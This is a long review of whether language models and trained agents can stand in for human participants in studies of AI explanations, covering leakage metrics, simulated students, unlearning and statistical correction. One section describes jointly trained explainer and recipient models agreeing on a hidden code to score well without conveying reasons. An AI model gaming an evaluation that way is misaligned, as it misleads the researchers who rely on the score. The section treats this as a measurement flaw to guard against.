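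Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had overlooked the odd layout among all the numbers. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the harm from seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better when they had to estimate each price before seeing its prediction. A trained agent processes every number it receives, so extra weights should not make it overlook the bathrooms. Testing the display only on an agent would probably not have revealed this harm.

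People's attention also fades during a study. The participants who edited summaries for Gröner and Chiou seemed tired by the end, and some had hurried from the start. Language models don't tire, but they make mistakes too. In Kenny and colleagues' dashboard task, they misread numbers or rules in about a fifth of the reviewed attempts.

Slips like these lower a model's score and could offset some of the overstatement, but this would help a researcher only if models slipped where people do, on long explanations and late in a session. An average error rate for one kind of prompt doesn't show whether they do. One easy check is to give the model the same explanation near the beginning and near the end of a long prompt. If its answers change, part of its explanation gain depends on the explanation's position in the prompt.

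### Codes that give away the answer

Any reader can use some label leaks, such as the estimate of the model's output in a LIME explanation or the opening words "this review is negative because", but other leaks work only for a recipient that has learned a code.

*The Explanation Game* scores explanations by how often a layperson recovers the classifier's output from them. If the layperson is a model trained together with the explainer, the pair can score well without conveying the classifier's reasons. They could agree that a highlighted comma means "positive" and a highlighted "the" means "negative", and score 100%. A person shown the comma would learn nothing from it. Pruthi and colleagues think the limits that *The Explanation Game* places on its layperson only partly solve this problem.

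*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) leaves the leaks in place and corrects the score for them. A simulator, which is a model in the recipient's role, predicts the explained model's output three times: from the case alone, from the case with the explanation, and from the explanation alone. If the last prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is then

½ × (gain on cases with leaking explanations + gain on cases with non-leaking ones),

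where each gain is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those cases accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, and on the other 20 it falls from 60% to 50%. The ordinary explanation gain is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 points. The adjusted score is ½ × (30 − 10) = 10 points, because the cases without leaks now count as much as the rest.

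An explanation can state the answer and also give a good reason for it, so the correction keeps leaking explanations in the score but averages the two groups so that they don't dominate it. The score is unreliable when either group is small. Pruthi and colleagues note that it is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do. Suppose 99 explanations leak, with the same 30-point gain, and one does not. If that one turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the score is ½ × (30 + 100) = 65 points. If it does the reverse, the score is −35.

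The test for leakage also depends on the simulator. A simulator trained on coded explanations will recognise a code that no person would, which helps warn of leakage. But the adjusted score still measures a model's performance, so it applies to people only as well as the model represents them.

### What withholding the explanation fixes

Student models avoid the problem more simply because they see no explanations during the test. Pruthi and colleagues tested this protection with highlights designed to give away the teacher's output. They highlighted the first 10% of the review if the output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. Any recipient who saw these highlights while answering could score 100% without reading the review. The table gives the students' simulation accuracy in percent on new reviews without highlights.

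| Student and training method | Reviews | No highlights | Highlights that code the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention regularisation | 1,000 | 91.5 | 82.8 |
| BERT, attention regularisation | 2,000 | 92.6 | 88.3 |
| BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation | 1,000 | 78.2 | 68.0 |
| BiLSTM without attention, multitask learning | 4,000 | 71.1 | 77.4 |

The code made the students that used attention regularisation perform worse, probably because the penalty pushed their attention to the opening fifth of every review, wherever the reviewer's opinion was. A person who saw that only the opening lines were ever highlighted could ignore the highlights and lose little, while the students had to follow them. The BERT student's loss of 8.7 points is therefore evidence that the test resists cheating, but it is a poor estimate of how much useless highlights would harm a person.

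The last row of the table shows a problem that remains when the explanation is withheld. For the BiLSTM without attention, highlights that only coded the answer raised accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 6.0 for LIME highlights and 4.7 for random ones. Only the LIME gain was statistically significant, but its size is not evidence that the student learned anything from the words LIME chose. Most of the gain probably came from the extra training task, a benefit people don't get. Researchers can correct for this by comparing LIME with random or coded highlights instead of no highlights. For this student, LIME's gain was 1.3 points larger than that of random highlights and 0.3 points smaller than that of coded ones.

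Explanations can also encode information other than the answer. An explainer that scores every word could, in principle, use the pattern of scores to signal how close the teacher was to giving a different answer. That would help a student learn where the teacher switches between answers, and the student would retain this after the highlights were removed. People would see only slightly darker shading in some reviews. Pruthi and colleagues left little room for such a signal in their comparison, because every method had to highlight the same share of words. Fernandes and colleagues' explainer does score every word, but it has only one adjustable weight per attention head, 48 in all for movie reviews, which makes an elaborate code unlikely.

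### Shortcuts that people take

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in studies of people making decisions with an AI, the most common mistake people make is accepting its wrong answers. Explanations have often made this worse by leading people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. In one study they describe, researchers made people think before they could rely on the AI, for example by delaying its explanation. People then accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so they gained little overall.

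A trained agent may also copy the AI's answer, but it learns from correct answers when copying is right. If the training set contains enough of the AI's mistakes and some sign that distinguishes them, the agent will learn to overrule the AI. Its score can then rise with an explanation that makes people more trusting and less accurate. Such an agent would miss the problem in the invented example with the plates of food, where a persuasive explanation raised agreement with the AI and lowered decision accuracy.

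An agent can also resemble people by accident. One apartment in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' test had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. People who had the model's help estimated its price less accurately than people who had no model, and those who saw the model's weights were the least accurate. An agent trained only on ordinary apartments, where the model's predictions were good, might also have copied the model here. Whether it did would depend on which apartments the researchers trained it on, a choice that has nothing to do with how people think.

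People also take shortcuts when they interpret explanations. In one pilot, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score means that the measurement's value contributes to a high price. This is true, but several participants answered the question by assuming that a longer item would cost more if length had a positive score. They said afterwards that the instructions had given them this strategy, although the instructions contained no strategy. It works for LIME but fails for SHAP when an item is just past the length at which its price peaks.

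For the final study, Chen and colleagues shortened the definition to say only that the score represents a measurement's contribution to the price, hoping that people would learn from the feedback instead. The workers who saw SHAP scores answered 50.3% of the practice questions correctly and 41.4% of the test questions, where they got no feedback. Some of them may still have been using the rule from the pilots.

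The agents could not have revealed this problem because they received only a row of numbers, not the instructions, and their score would have been the same under either definition. A language model would read the instructions and might misread them too, so researchers could test whether its accuracy changes with the wording. Even if its accuracy didn't change, people might still make the same mistake.

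Chen and colleagues suggest that people could define the strategies an agent should follow, so a known shortcut could be made into a stand-in. For the furniture question, the stand-in would be a program that answers "yes" whenever length has a positive score. It would need no training, and running it on all the items with LIME scores and again with SHAP scores would show how often the shortcut leads to the wrong answer under each method. The researchers would need to know the shortcut first, and in this case they found it by reading a few pilot participants' explanations of how they had answered.

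## Prior knowledge and the difficulty of simulating someone who does not know

An explanation helps someone most when they lack the knowledge it supplies. Researchers can program a stand-in to take a known shortcut, but it is much harder to make a capable language model lack knowledge it already has. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a solution method it has learned, so expert habits shape its reasoning even when it plays a beginner.

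### How knowledge erases a gain or creates one

Suppose a recipient answers yes/no questions. It already knows the answers to a share k of them, and the explanation lets it work out the answers to a share u of the rest. It guesses whatever remains and gets half of it right. Then

accuracy without the explanation = k + (1 − k)/2

explanation gain = (1 − k) × u/2.

In one hypothetical task, the recipient decides whether a common medicine is safe for a patient, and the explanation states a textbook rule. In another, the recipient predicts the output of a hospital's classifier, whose rule nobody outside the hospital knows. The explanation says that the classifier flagged an earlier patient because of poor kidney function. The new patients' records don't mention kidney function and give only laboratory values, such as blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail.

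| Task and recipient | k | u | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook rule, novice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Textbook rule, language model | 0.9 | 1.0 | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| Hospital's classifier, novice | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Hospital's classifier, language model | 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 95% | 45 points |

Under the textbook rule, the model's prior knowledge removes most of the gain. Mayne and colleagues divided by the largest possible gain, but this overcorrects, because it gives the model 100% and the novice 50%.

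The problem is harder to detect in the hospital task because both recipients start at chance, so a researcher checking for a ceiling effect would find nothing wrong. The model gains 45 points because it knows what a high creatinine level means. Subtracting its score without the explanation doesn't remove this advantage, since the knowledge becomes useful only once the explanation has pointed to the kidneys.

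### Telling a model to be a novice

The simplest way to simulate a novice is to ask a model to act as one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tried this with 21 language models on questions from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They had data from real test-takers on how hard each question was. For 70.4% of the medical questions that ranked in the hardest third for people, at least nine in ten models gave the right answer.

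Telling the models to answer as a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than 1%. In the published scores, accuracy fell in only 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam, and the largest drop was 5.5 points. GPT-4o scored 95.2% on the medical questions with no role and 96.0% as a weak student. Li and colleagues deliberately did not describe what a weak student is like, so a more detailed prompt might have worked better.

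Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated children with much more detailed prompts, which listed each child's knowledge, misconceptions and way of reasoning. Teachers practised on these children, and the researchers examined 130 conversations in which a child had departed from its profile. In the subtraction lessons, 66.9% of the departures showed knowledge or methods the child should not have had. Another 12.4% showed the child noticing its own misconception, or learning against its profile.

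The researchers then gave five model configurations the teacher's words that had triggered a departure. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the child, departed from the subtraction profile again in 61.7% of trials when it saw only a single question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation. On a science lesson, it did so in 21.6% of trials with a single question and 33% to 47% with the conversation. More capable models generally departed from the profile less often, but within conversations GPT-5.5 did so more often with high reasoning effort than with none. Xu and colleagues chose conversations that contained a departure, so these rates don't measure how often simulated children depart from their profiles in general. They suggest, however, that a quiz of single questions is too easy a test for a simulated novice that will later read and discuss explanations.

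*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) requires a simulated novice to correct itself only when feedback addresses its misconception. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would answer 26 to 52 − 38. Feedback on borrowing might lead the child to 14, but feedback on writing the columns neatly should not. A model that answers 14 after either kind of feedback is using knowledge it already had, and a study with that model would measure the same gain from both explanations.

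Simulated novices also don't sound like real ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models' spoken-style reasoning was more coherent, wordier and more focused on the solution than that of real learners. Giving the models more context made their reasoning even wordier and more coherent.

Yuan and colleagues want every simulated learner to come with a statement of what it knows, where its errors come from and how instruction changes it. Their scale runs from learners with no such statement to learners calibrated against human data. A learner prompted with only a role, such as "a non-technical end user", belongs at the bottom.

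### Weaker models and missing facts

A small or old model doesn't have to pretend not to know things that it really doesn't know. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used simulated classes to estimate how hard maths questions are for real students, and models that were weaker at maths gave better estimates. The best correlation with students' success rates was 0.78, for Gemma-2-27b at grade 12, while Llama-3-8b reached only 0.42 to 0.44.

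However, a weak model does not necessarily have the same gaps in knowledge as a student. Li and colleagues treated their 21 models as a class and measured how hard each question was for it. The correlation between difficulty for the models and difficulty for people was 0.39 on SAT maths and only 0.13 on the medical exam. Llama2-7B, the weakest model overall, answered 71% of the medical licensing questions correctly but 23% of the SAT maths questions, a profile that would be hard to find in a person. Small models also read less well, so they may struggle with text that a lay reader can follow. In Carro and colleagues' study, the small Gemma model's performance fell to chance after it read debates that helped people.

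The alternative is to keep a strong model and hide the facts from it. Khan and colleagues' judges had not read the story they judged, and Kenny and colleagues replaced the drink-driving formula with an invented one. In the formula above, both methods bring k close to zero but leave u unchanged. The model can still compare quotations more systematically than most people without having seen the story, and do arithmetic on five examples without having seen the formula. Kenny and colleagues did not test whether models and people made the same errors.

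Inventing facts may also have a side effect, because models can often distinguish invented things from real ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures the probability that a model assigns to a named mineral, river or company being real. On invented names, the model's separation of real from fictional was 0.938 before it was trained on false facts and 0.842 after one kind of training. A person who reads about an unfamiliar mineral will usually assume that it exists. It is an open question whether a model uses an explanation differently when it assigns a low probability to its subject being real. Running the same study with obscure real names would be an easy way to test this.

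### Training on recorded mistakes

The best evidence on how closely simulated students resemble real ones comes from *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The study used about 2,000 online conversations in which a tutor helped a middle-school student with a maths question. A model read a conversation up to some point and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the student's real one.

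| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with instructions only | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning first | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on student messages | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of this student's behaviour | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |

Training made a small model more like students in its wording and in what it did, such as answering, asking or just acknowledging the tutor. The prompted models' slightly better match on correctness is misleading because both they and the students mostly answered correctly. Real student messages averaged 4.1 words. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.9 even with an example dialogue in its prompt, while the most heavily trained Llama model averaged 2.3.

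The last column matters most for explanations, since an explanation often helps by correcting a particular error. The trained model made the same error as the student in about one case in fifteen. This is a severe test, because two real students with the same history might also make different errors, and Scarlatos and colleagues say that nobody knows how high a perfect simulation would score. But even the summary, which revealed how the student behaved in that same conversation, raised the match only to 18.7%. The simulated students also all behaved much alike, whereas some real students were terse, some were talkative and some sounded helpless throughout.

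A model can learn a specific misconception more easily than it can guess which one a student holds. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained models on synthetic errors, which made them better at producing the wrong answer a given misconception leads to. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model learning a single misconception needs correct examples mixed into its training. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to answer at different ability levels and reported correlations with real exam difficulty that were encouraging but not good enough for high-stakes tests.

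All of this concerns how students answer before or during help. *StudentSim* (2026) treats how closely a simulator follows an individual student after guidance as a question for controlled studies in which real students get the same guidance. An explanation study depends on how accurate the simulator is after guidance.

### Removing what a model knows

Machine unlearning is further training that suppresses chosen knowledge and leaves the rest as intact as possible. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, applied it to Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on up to half of the questions about 16 common topics, then tested it on other questions about the same topics. Its score fell from about 85% to about 75%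 after the lightest unlearning, and to below 50% after the two heaviest levels.

The researchers then taught the model again, either with the original answers or with explanations that a stronger model wrote in response to its mistakes. Both partly restored its accuracy, and explanations worked better than answers alone. The model also corrected one of its own explanations. It had claimed that a Python keyword hides an earlier error for security reasons, but after teaching it correctly said that the keyword links the two errors.

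Song and colleagues call this genuine conceptual change, but in the dialogues the model trained on the feedback and then retried the same question, so it may have just memorized the feedback. Its mistakes came from wrong options the researchers supplied, not from records of what beginners get wrong, and the study included no human novices. Song and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method produces more novice-like responses than prompting, but in the limitations section they leave that comparison to future work. Unlearning can control how much a model gets wrong, which Li and colleagues could not do with prompting, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a model err or learn like a beginner.

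### Learners built from a theory of learning

A model's errors can fall with practice as a person's do, but for a different reason. In *TutorGym*, Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan (2025) ran GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 through 30 step-by-step maths tutoring programs that 192 people had used. The program marked the model's answer after each step and the marked answer was added to the prompt for later steps. Over the 3 to 10 problems in each program, the models' average error rates fell along curves that were "qualitatively quite similar" to people's. The researchers doubt the models learned any maths, since they had seen more maths problems in training than a person solves in a lifetime. They suspect the marked answers mainly showed the models where on the screen to enter things and in what order.

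In a different tradition, researchers start with a theory of how people acquire skills and write it as a program. The program in *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) can initially only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Given a problem, it applies the most useful skill that fits. If none fits, it asks the tutor for a demonstration. Suppose the tutor writes 6 as the common denominator for two fractions with denominators 2 and 3. The program searches for operations that would produce 6, finds 2 × 3, drops the particular numbers and stores "multiply the denominators" as a skill. Later feedback changes when the program uses the skill and its estimate of the skill's reliability.

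MacLellan tested whether such learners could predict the results of two classroom-style experiments that other researchers had already run. In the first, 79 students practised 24 fraction additions and 24 multiplications, some in blocks of one type and others in mixed order. Each student had a simulated counterpart that received the same problems in the same order but gave its own answers and got its own feedback. Students and simulated learners then took an eight-question post-test without help.

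The second experiment used invented puzzles with boxes and arrows, which 202 online workers had solved. The workers had to discover the rule for the hard puzzles from feedback on their answers. In the "constrained" version, only the right rule gave a whole number, while in the other version wrong rules did too.

In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that mixed practice made a correct answer more likely than blocked practice did.

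| Measure | People | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions: errors on the first problem | 53.8% | 100% |
| Fractions: odds ratio for mixed order, during practice | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Fractions: odds ratio for mixed order, post-test | 2.35 | 7.75 |
| Puzzles: accuracy, constrained | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Puzzles: accuracy, unconstrained | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The simulated learners got all three directions right, including the finding that mixed practice hurts at first and helps later, though MacLellan did not fit them to the students' answers. This is encouraging, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so it does not yet show that the simulations are reliable. The human post-test effect was also only just significant (its interval runs from 1.0 to 5.5).

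The simulated learners overstated the size of the post-test effect. By the fitted figures, a typical student's chance of correctly adding two fractions with different denominators was about 59% after blocked practice and 77% after mixed practice, while a simulated learner's was about 11% and 48%. The simulated figures were therefore 48 points too low after blocked practice and 29 points too low after mixed practice. These calibration errors differ by slightly more than the human gap of 18 points, so the simulation was not guaranteed to rank the two kinds of practice in the right order.

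MacLellan attributes the simulated learners' inaccurate absolute scores to prior knowledge. Many students already knew some fractions, while every simulated learner began with none. Language models have the opposite problem, because they know too much. On the hard puzzles, which kept people from using what they knew, the absolute scores matched almost exactly. (The reported odds ratios for the puzzles, 0.17 for people and 0.46 for simulated learners, differ widely, but only the human analysis accounted for differences between individuals. The raw accuracies give odds ratios of about 0.41 and 0.46.) Researchers could give simulated learners prior knowledge to match each student's, but the existing ways of estimating it need data from the students.

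Researchers can also use a learner of this kind to test why something works. The psychologists who designed the puzzles thought that constrained ones helped because whole numbers are easier to calculate with. The program calculates with fractions just as easily, yet it also did better on constrained puzzles. MacLellan suggests that this is because fewer rules fit the answer. In one unconstrained puzzle, for example, 7 − 3, 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 all give the correct answer, 4. The program's results show that reducing this ambiguity is enough to produce the effect, although easier calculation might still add to it for people.

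The program learns from demonstrations and marks, and it can't read. To test a written explanation on the program, a researcher would have to translate the text into steps by hand, deciding in advance what a student would take from it. So far the program's successes have been with the order and design of problems.

### What people know that a student model does not

A student model trained from scratch has no prior beliefs about subjects such as films, dogs or drinking, and it learns a mistaken teacher's labels as readily as correct ones. People already have beliefs that affect what they expect a model to do. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), participants predicting an image classifier's output assumed by default that it would classify images as they did.

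*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) turns this into a model of the recipient. People begin with the answer they would give themselves, then ask how well the AI's explanation fits each possible output:

belief after the explanation ∝ belief before × fit of the explanation.

Suppose 70% of people think a photograph shows a dog and 30% a wolf, and the explanation highlights the snow in the background. If the explanation's fit is 0.2 for "dog" and 0.8 for "wolf", multiplying each share by its fit gives 0.14 and 0.24. After normalizing, the predicted share who expect the classifier to say "wolf" rises from 30% to 63%. This stand-in includes human beliefs, but researchers have to collect them from people first. The theory's predictions must at least be more accurate than the starting beliefs alone.

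Prior beliefs help people predict a model whenever it is right for ordinary reasons. People need no training to see which way an empty stomach affects a breath test, while a student model would need examples. When the explained model is wrong, the same beliefs mislead people, as they did with a version of SafeLimit that was always wrong. Explanations can weaken or strengthen people's reliance on these beliefs. In the image study, heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier made people less likely to expect the correct label. This improved their predictions when the classifier was wrong, but the effect was at least as large when the classifier was right, which made their predictions worse. Example images had the opposite effect, strengthening people's own beliefs on images that the classifier got right.

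It is easy to mistake a recipient's prior beliefs for understanding of an explanation. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that participants in an earlier study probably relied on their own knowledge alone, because they had no training phase and the model mostly agreed with them. It recommends adding a poor model whose outputs differ from what people believe, so that participants can succeed only by learning from the explanation. The same design would help when the recipients are language models, since they can also rely on prior knowledge.

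### Lay readers, experts and students

Current language models imitate lay readers best, at least in their opinions of an explanation. In the film and iris studies, the models' preferences broadly matched people's. Models match lay readers much less consistently on how much an explanation improves accuracy, and a match is most plausible when the subject is new to both the model and the reader.

A model needs to suppress less of its knowledge to simulate an expert. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer about 95% of medical licensing questions correctly, so neither has to feign ignorance to simulate a doctor. But exam knowledge is only part of expertise. In Kenny and colleagues' benchmark, models matched the human ranking less well on the healthcare professionals' dashboard task than on the film ratings. The trained agents in the fraud study also predicted individual analysts' decisions poorly.

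Students who lack the knowledge are the hardest to imitate. Telling a strong model to act like one barely lowers its scores, and training on real conversations reproduces students' writing style far better than their mistakes. Of the methods above, only the program built from a theory of learning has predicted how a change in teaching affects students' later test scores, and it did so for fractions, with learners who started with no knowledge.

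## Combining a few human answers with many model answers

A model student can be useful even if researchers don't trust it. They can use it to choose which explanations to show people, combine its answers with human ones so that its errors cancel, or use it to find badly worded questions before anyone answers them. It is riskier to check a model against people in one setting and then rely on it alone in another. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues that matching people on some tasks is not sufficient evidence that a model will match them on related ones.

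Replacing people entirely with a model can give misleading results even when the model is accurate. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When its labels were analysed as if they were human, the estimate was still off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Errors cause this kind of bias when they fall mostly in one of the groups being compared.

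### Screening candidates before people see them

A team with 20 candidate explanations and 400 participants could show each explanation to 20 people. If a model student first cuts the list to four, 100 people can see each remaining explanation, and the standard error of its average falls by more than half. Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed SimEvals for this kind of screening. Kenny and colleagues also want simulated participants to complement user tests, not replace them.

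A screen can advance an explanation that does not help people. This wastes money, but the human study of the finalists will usually expose the mistake. However, if ten useless finalists are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look helpful. A screen can also drop an explanation that would have helped, and that mistake goes unnoticed because the explanation is never tested on people.

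Simulated psychology experiments give some idea of how often a screen advances the wrong candidates. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If 10 of 50 candidate explanations help, a screen with those rates would advance 8 of those 10 and 33 of the 40 that don't help. About 20% of the finalists would be useful, the same share as before the screen. Both rates are the top of a range, and some of the non-significant human results may be real effects that the original studies were too small to detect, so an actual screen might do better.

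Ranking the candidates and keeping the top few should work better than keeping every significant one. Across two large collections of experiments, simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.85 and 0.5, although the models overestimated the effects. The ranking is least reliable where candidates are close. In one project that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and its two mistakes were on smaller effects. A team should therefore treat candidates with similar scores as tied.

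Measuring how often a screen drops useful explanations takes many human tests. If people test five rejects drawn at random from a large pile and none helps, up to 45% of the pile could still be useful. Ruling out a share above 10% takes 29 useless rejects in a row, which is far more testing than the screen saved in the example with 20 candidates. Teams could pool this evidence across many projects. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used models to choose their studies, along with the final human results. Such reports would show how many finalists failed, but they would reveal useful explanations that were dropped only if each team had also tested a few rejects.

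### Correcting a model's average with human answers

Statistical correction keeps people in every comparison and uses the model only to make the human result more precise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of machine predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to simulated participants. In this design, human answers are the standard, and model answers are extra evidence that may or may not be informative.

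Suppose n people each answer a question with an explanation in view, and score 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. The model predicts the score of each of these people from a description of the person and the question. It then makes the same kind of prediction for N further cases that no person has answered. The corrected average, in the form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives, is

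λ × (average model prediction over the N cases) + average over the n people of (human score − λ × model prediction).

In symbols, with Y for human scores and f for model predictions,

θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − λfᵢ).

The weight λ sets how much the model counts. At λ = 0 the formula gives the ordinary human average.

In an invented example, 200 people get 62% of the answers right. The model predicts 78% for the cases these people saw and 80% for 10,000 others. With λ = 0.5, the first part is 0.5 × 80 = 40, the second is 62 − 0.5 × 78 = 23, and the corrected average is 63%. The model's predictions are 16 points too high, but this error cancels because it raises the first part and lowers the second by the same amount. The two-point difference between the model's averages remains, which suggests that the 200 people happened to get slightly harder cases. The formula adds half of that difference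 to the human average.

This is also why the estimate stays unbiased when the model is wrong. Write h for the true human average and m for the model's average over the whole population of cases. If both sets of cases are random samples from that population, the expected value of the estimate is

λm + (h − λm) = h,

whatever m is. A model that predicted at random would add noise but no bias.

The cancellation fails if the two sets differ. If the 10,000 further cases described doctors while the 200 people were psychology students, the model might predict 90% for the first group and 78% for the second. The corrected average would be 68%, six points above what the students scored, only because of the mismatch. Researchers can avoid this by drawing the questions and participant descriptions for both sets from the same pool, or by reweighting when they know how the two sets differ. Even then, the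 result describes the population that the human participants came from, so a study of online workers doesn't give a result about clinicians, however many model answers it adds.

To estimate an explanation gain, researchers correct two averages, one with the explanation and one without it, then subtract the second from the first. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that does this with a separate weight for each condition, because a model may predict people's answers better in one than in the other.

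### How many people the model answers are worth

The average of n human scores has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single score. After the correction, each person contributes Y − λf, which has variance

σ² − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f).

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), and the minimum is σ²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human scores and model predictions. With very many model answers, their average adds almost no variance, so the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) people.

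| Correlation ρ | Share of variance left | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 208 |
| 0.35 | 88% | 228 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 267 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 556 |

The correlation ρ is between individual answers within one condition, so it measures how well the model predicts which people will get which questions right. A model can rank explanation types exactly as people do and still have a ρ of zero. For example, it might score exactly 20 points above people on every explanation type but be unable to tell an easy question from a hard one, or a careful participant from a careless one. Adding its answers to those of 200 people then gives no more precision than the 200 people alone. The same happens when a model gives every participant in a condition the same answer, as GPT-4o nearly did when it rated explanations in the iris study.

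Published figures sometimes allow a rough estimate of ρ. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o was right about as often as people but gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of claims. That implies a correlation of about 0.24 between a person's being right and the model's being right. With verdicts from 200 people, adding any number of GPT-4o's verdicts would make the estimate at most as precise as one from about 212 people.

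### Savings in practice

An econometrics paper, *Large Language Models* (2024), recommends collecting at least some human answers so that simulated participants "amplify, rather than fully replace, human subjects". The gains have so far been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which was worth at most 11,275 human decisions and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and predicted decisions. A 2025 application to two large social surveys, with 100 human answers as the standard, raised the effective sample size by up to 14%, which implies a similar correlation. Both projects measured choices or attitudes, not how well people use explanations.

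Whether such a gain is worthwhile depends on the size of the study. In van Loon and Kanopka's example, a human answer costs $5 and a model prediction costs one cent. At those prices, $1,100 of predictions would have replaced $6,375 of human answers in the moral-dilemma study. A study with 200 people would save about $130, which is less than the cost of a researcher's time to set up the correction.

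van Loon and Kanopka's own worked budget is much more favourable. With $5,000, a researcher can recruit 1,000 people, or 970 people and model predictions for 7,500 further cases. The second plan cuts the expected standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431, as if the researcher had recruited about 1,900 people. But the data are artificial, and the formulas that generated them build in correlations of about 0.77 and 0.64 between human and model answers. At the 0.35 seen in practice, the same money would buy the equivalent of roughly 1,100 people.

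Better models would raise the correlation, but people's answers also vary in ways that no model can predict. Suppose people have a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. Even a stand-in that estimated these chances exactly could not predict whether a particular person would answer correctly. Its correlation with human scores would be about 0.44, so combining its answers with those of 200 people would give about the same precision as 247 people alone.

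Small human samples cause another problem, because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few people. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced a way to choose λ from the data and described it as essentially never worse than using human answers alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only as the human sample grows large. For normally distributed answers, the correction beats human data alone only if

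ρ > 1/√(n − 2).

With 20 people, the correlation between human and model answers has to exceed 0.24 for the correction to help. The threshold rises to 0.35 if researchers estimate the weight on one half of the sample and apply it to the other, which prevents confidence intervals from coming out too narrow. With 200 people, the two thresholds fall to 0.07 and 0.10. Chen and colleagues had 20 workers per condition in their furniture study, so at the correlations found in practice a correction would have helped them little or not at all. Fixing the weight at 1 avoids having to estimate it but can be worse. When human and model answers are equally variable, it multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which increases the variance for any correlation below 0.5.

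Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. By the time researchers have enough people to estimate the model's error well, they may have enough to answer their question without the model. That is surely true of large effects, such as the 20-point benefit of LIME in the furniture study. The correction helps more with small ones. Detecting in crowdworkers the 2.6-point gain that the BERT students showed would take about 4,900 judgments per group, and a 13% increase in effective sample size would reduce that number by about 560.

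### Finding ambiguous questions before people answer them

Simulated participants can help researchers pilot a study even if their answers don't match people's. *UnexpectedParrots* argues that a question open to four incompatible readings is a bad question, whether people or models came up with the readings. Its system gives a draft study to 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds, and a second model checks their reasoning for signs that they interpreted a question differently.

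One survey asked how often people had seen AI-made content in the past 30 days. A simulated participant who knew little about AI doubted they could recognise such content and answered "Not sure". Another, who knew a lot about AI, answered "Often" because they expected to notice it. The question confused how much AI content people saw with how much they could recognise, and the answers alone would not have revealed this.

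The researchers compared the system with a human pilot and with a language model that critiqued the same survey of 112 questions without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms from 0 to 3.

| Source of criticism | Question-level criticisms | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated participants | 82 | 2.44 |
| Language model without simulation | 34 | 2.31 |
| Six paid participants | 103 | 1.53 |

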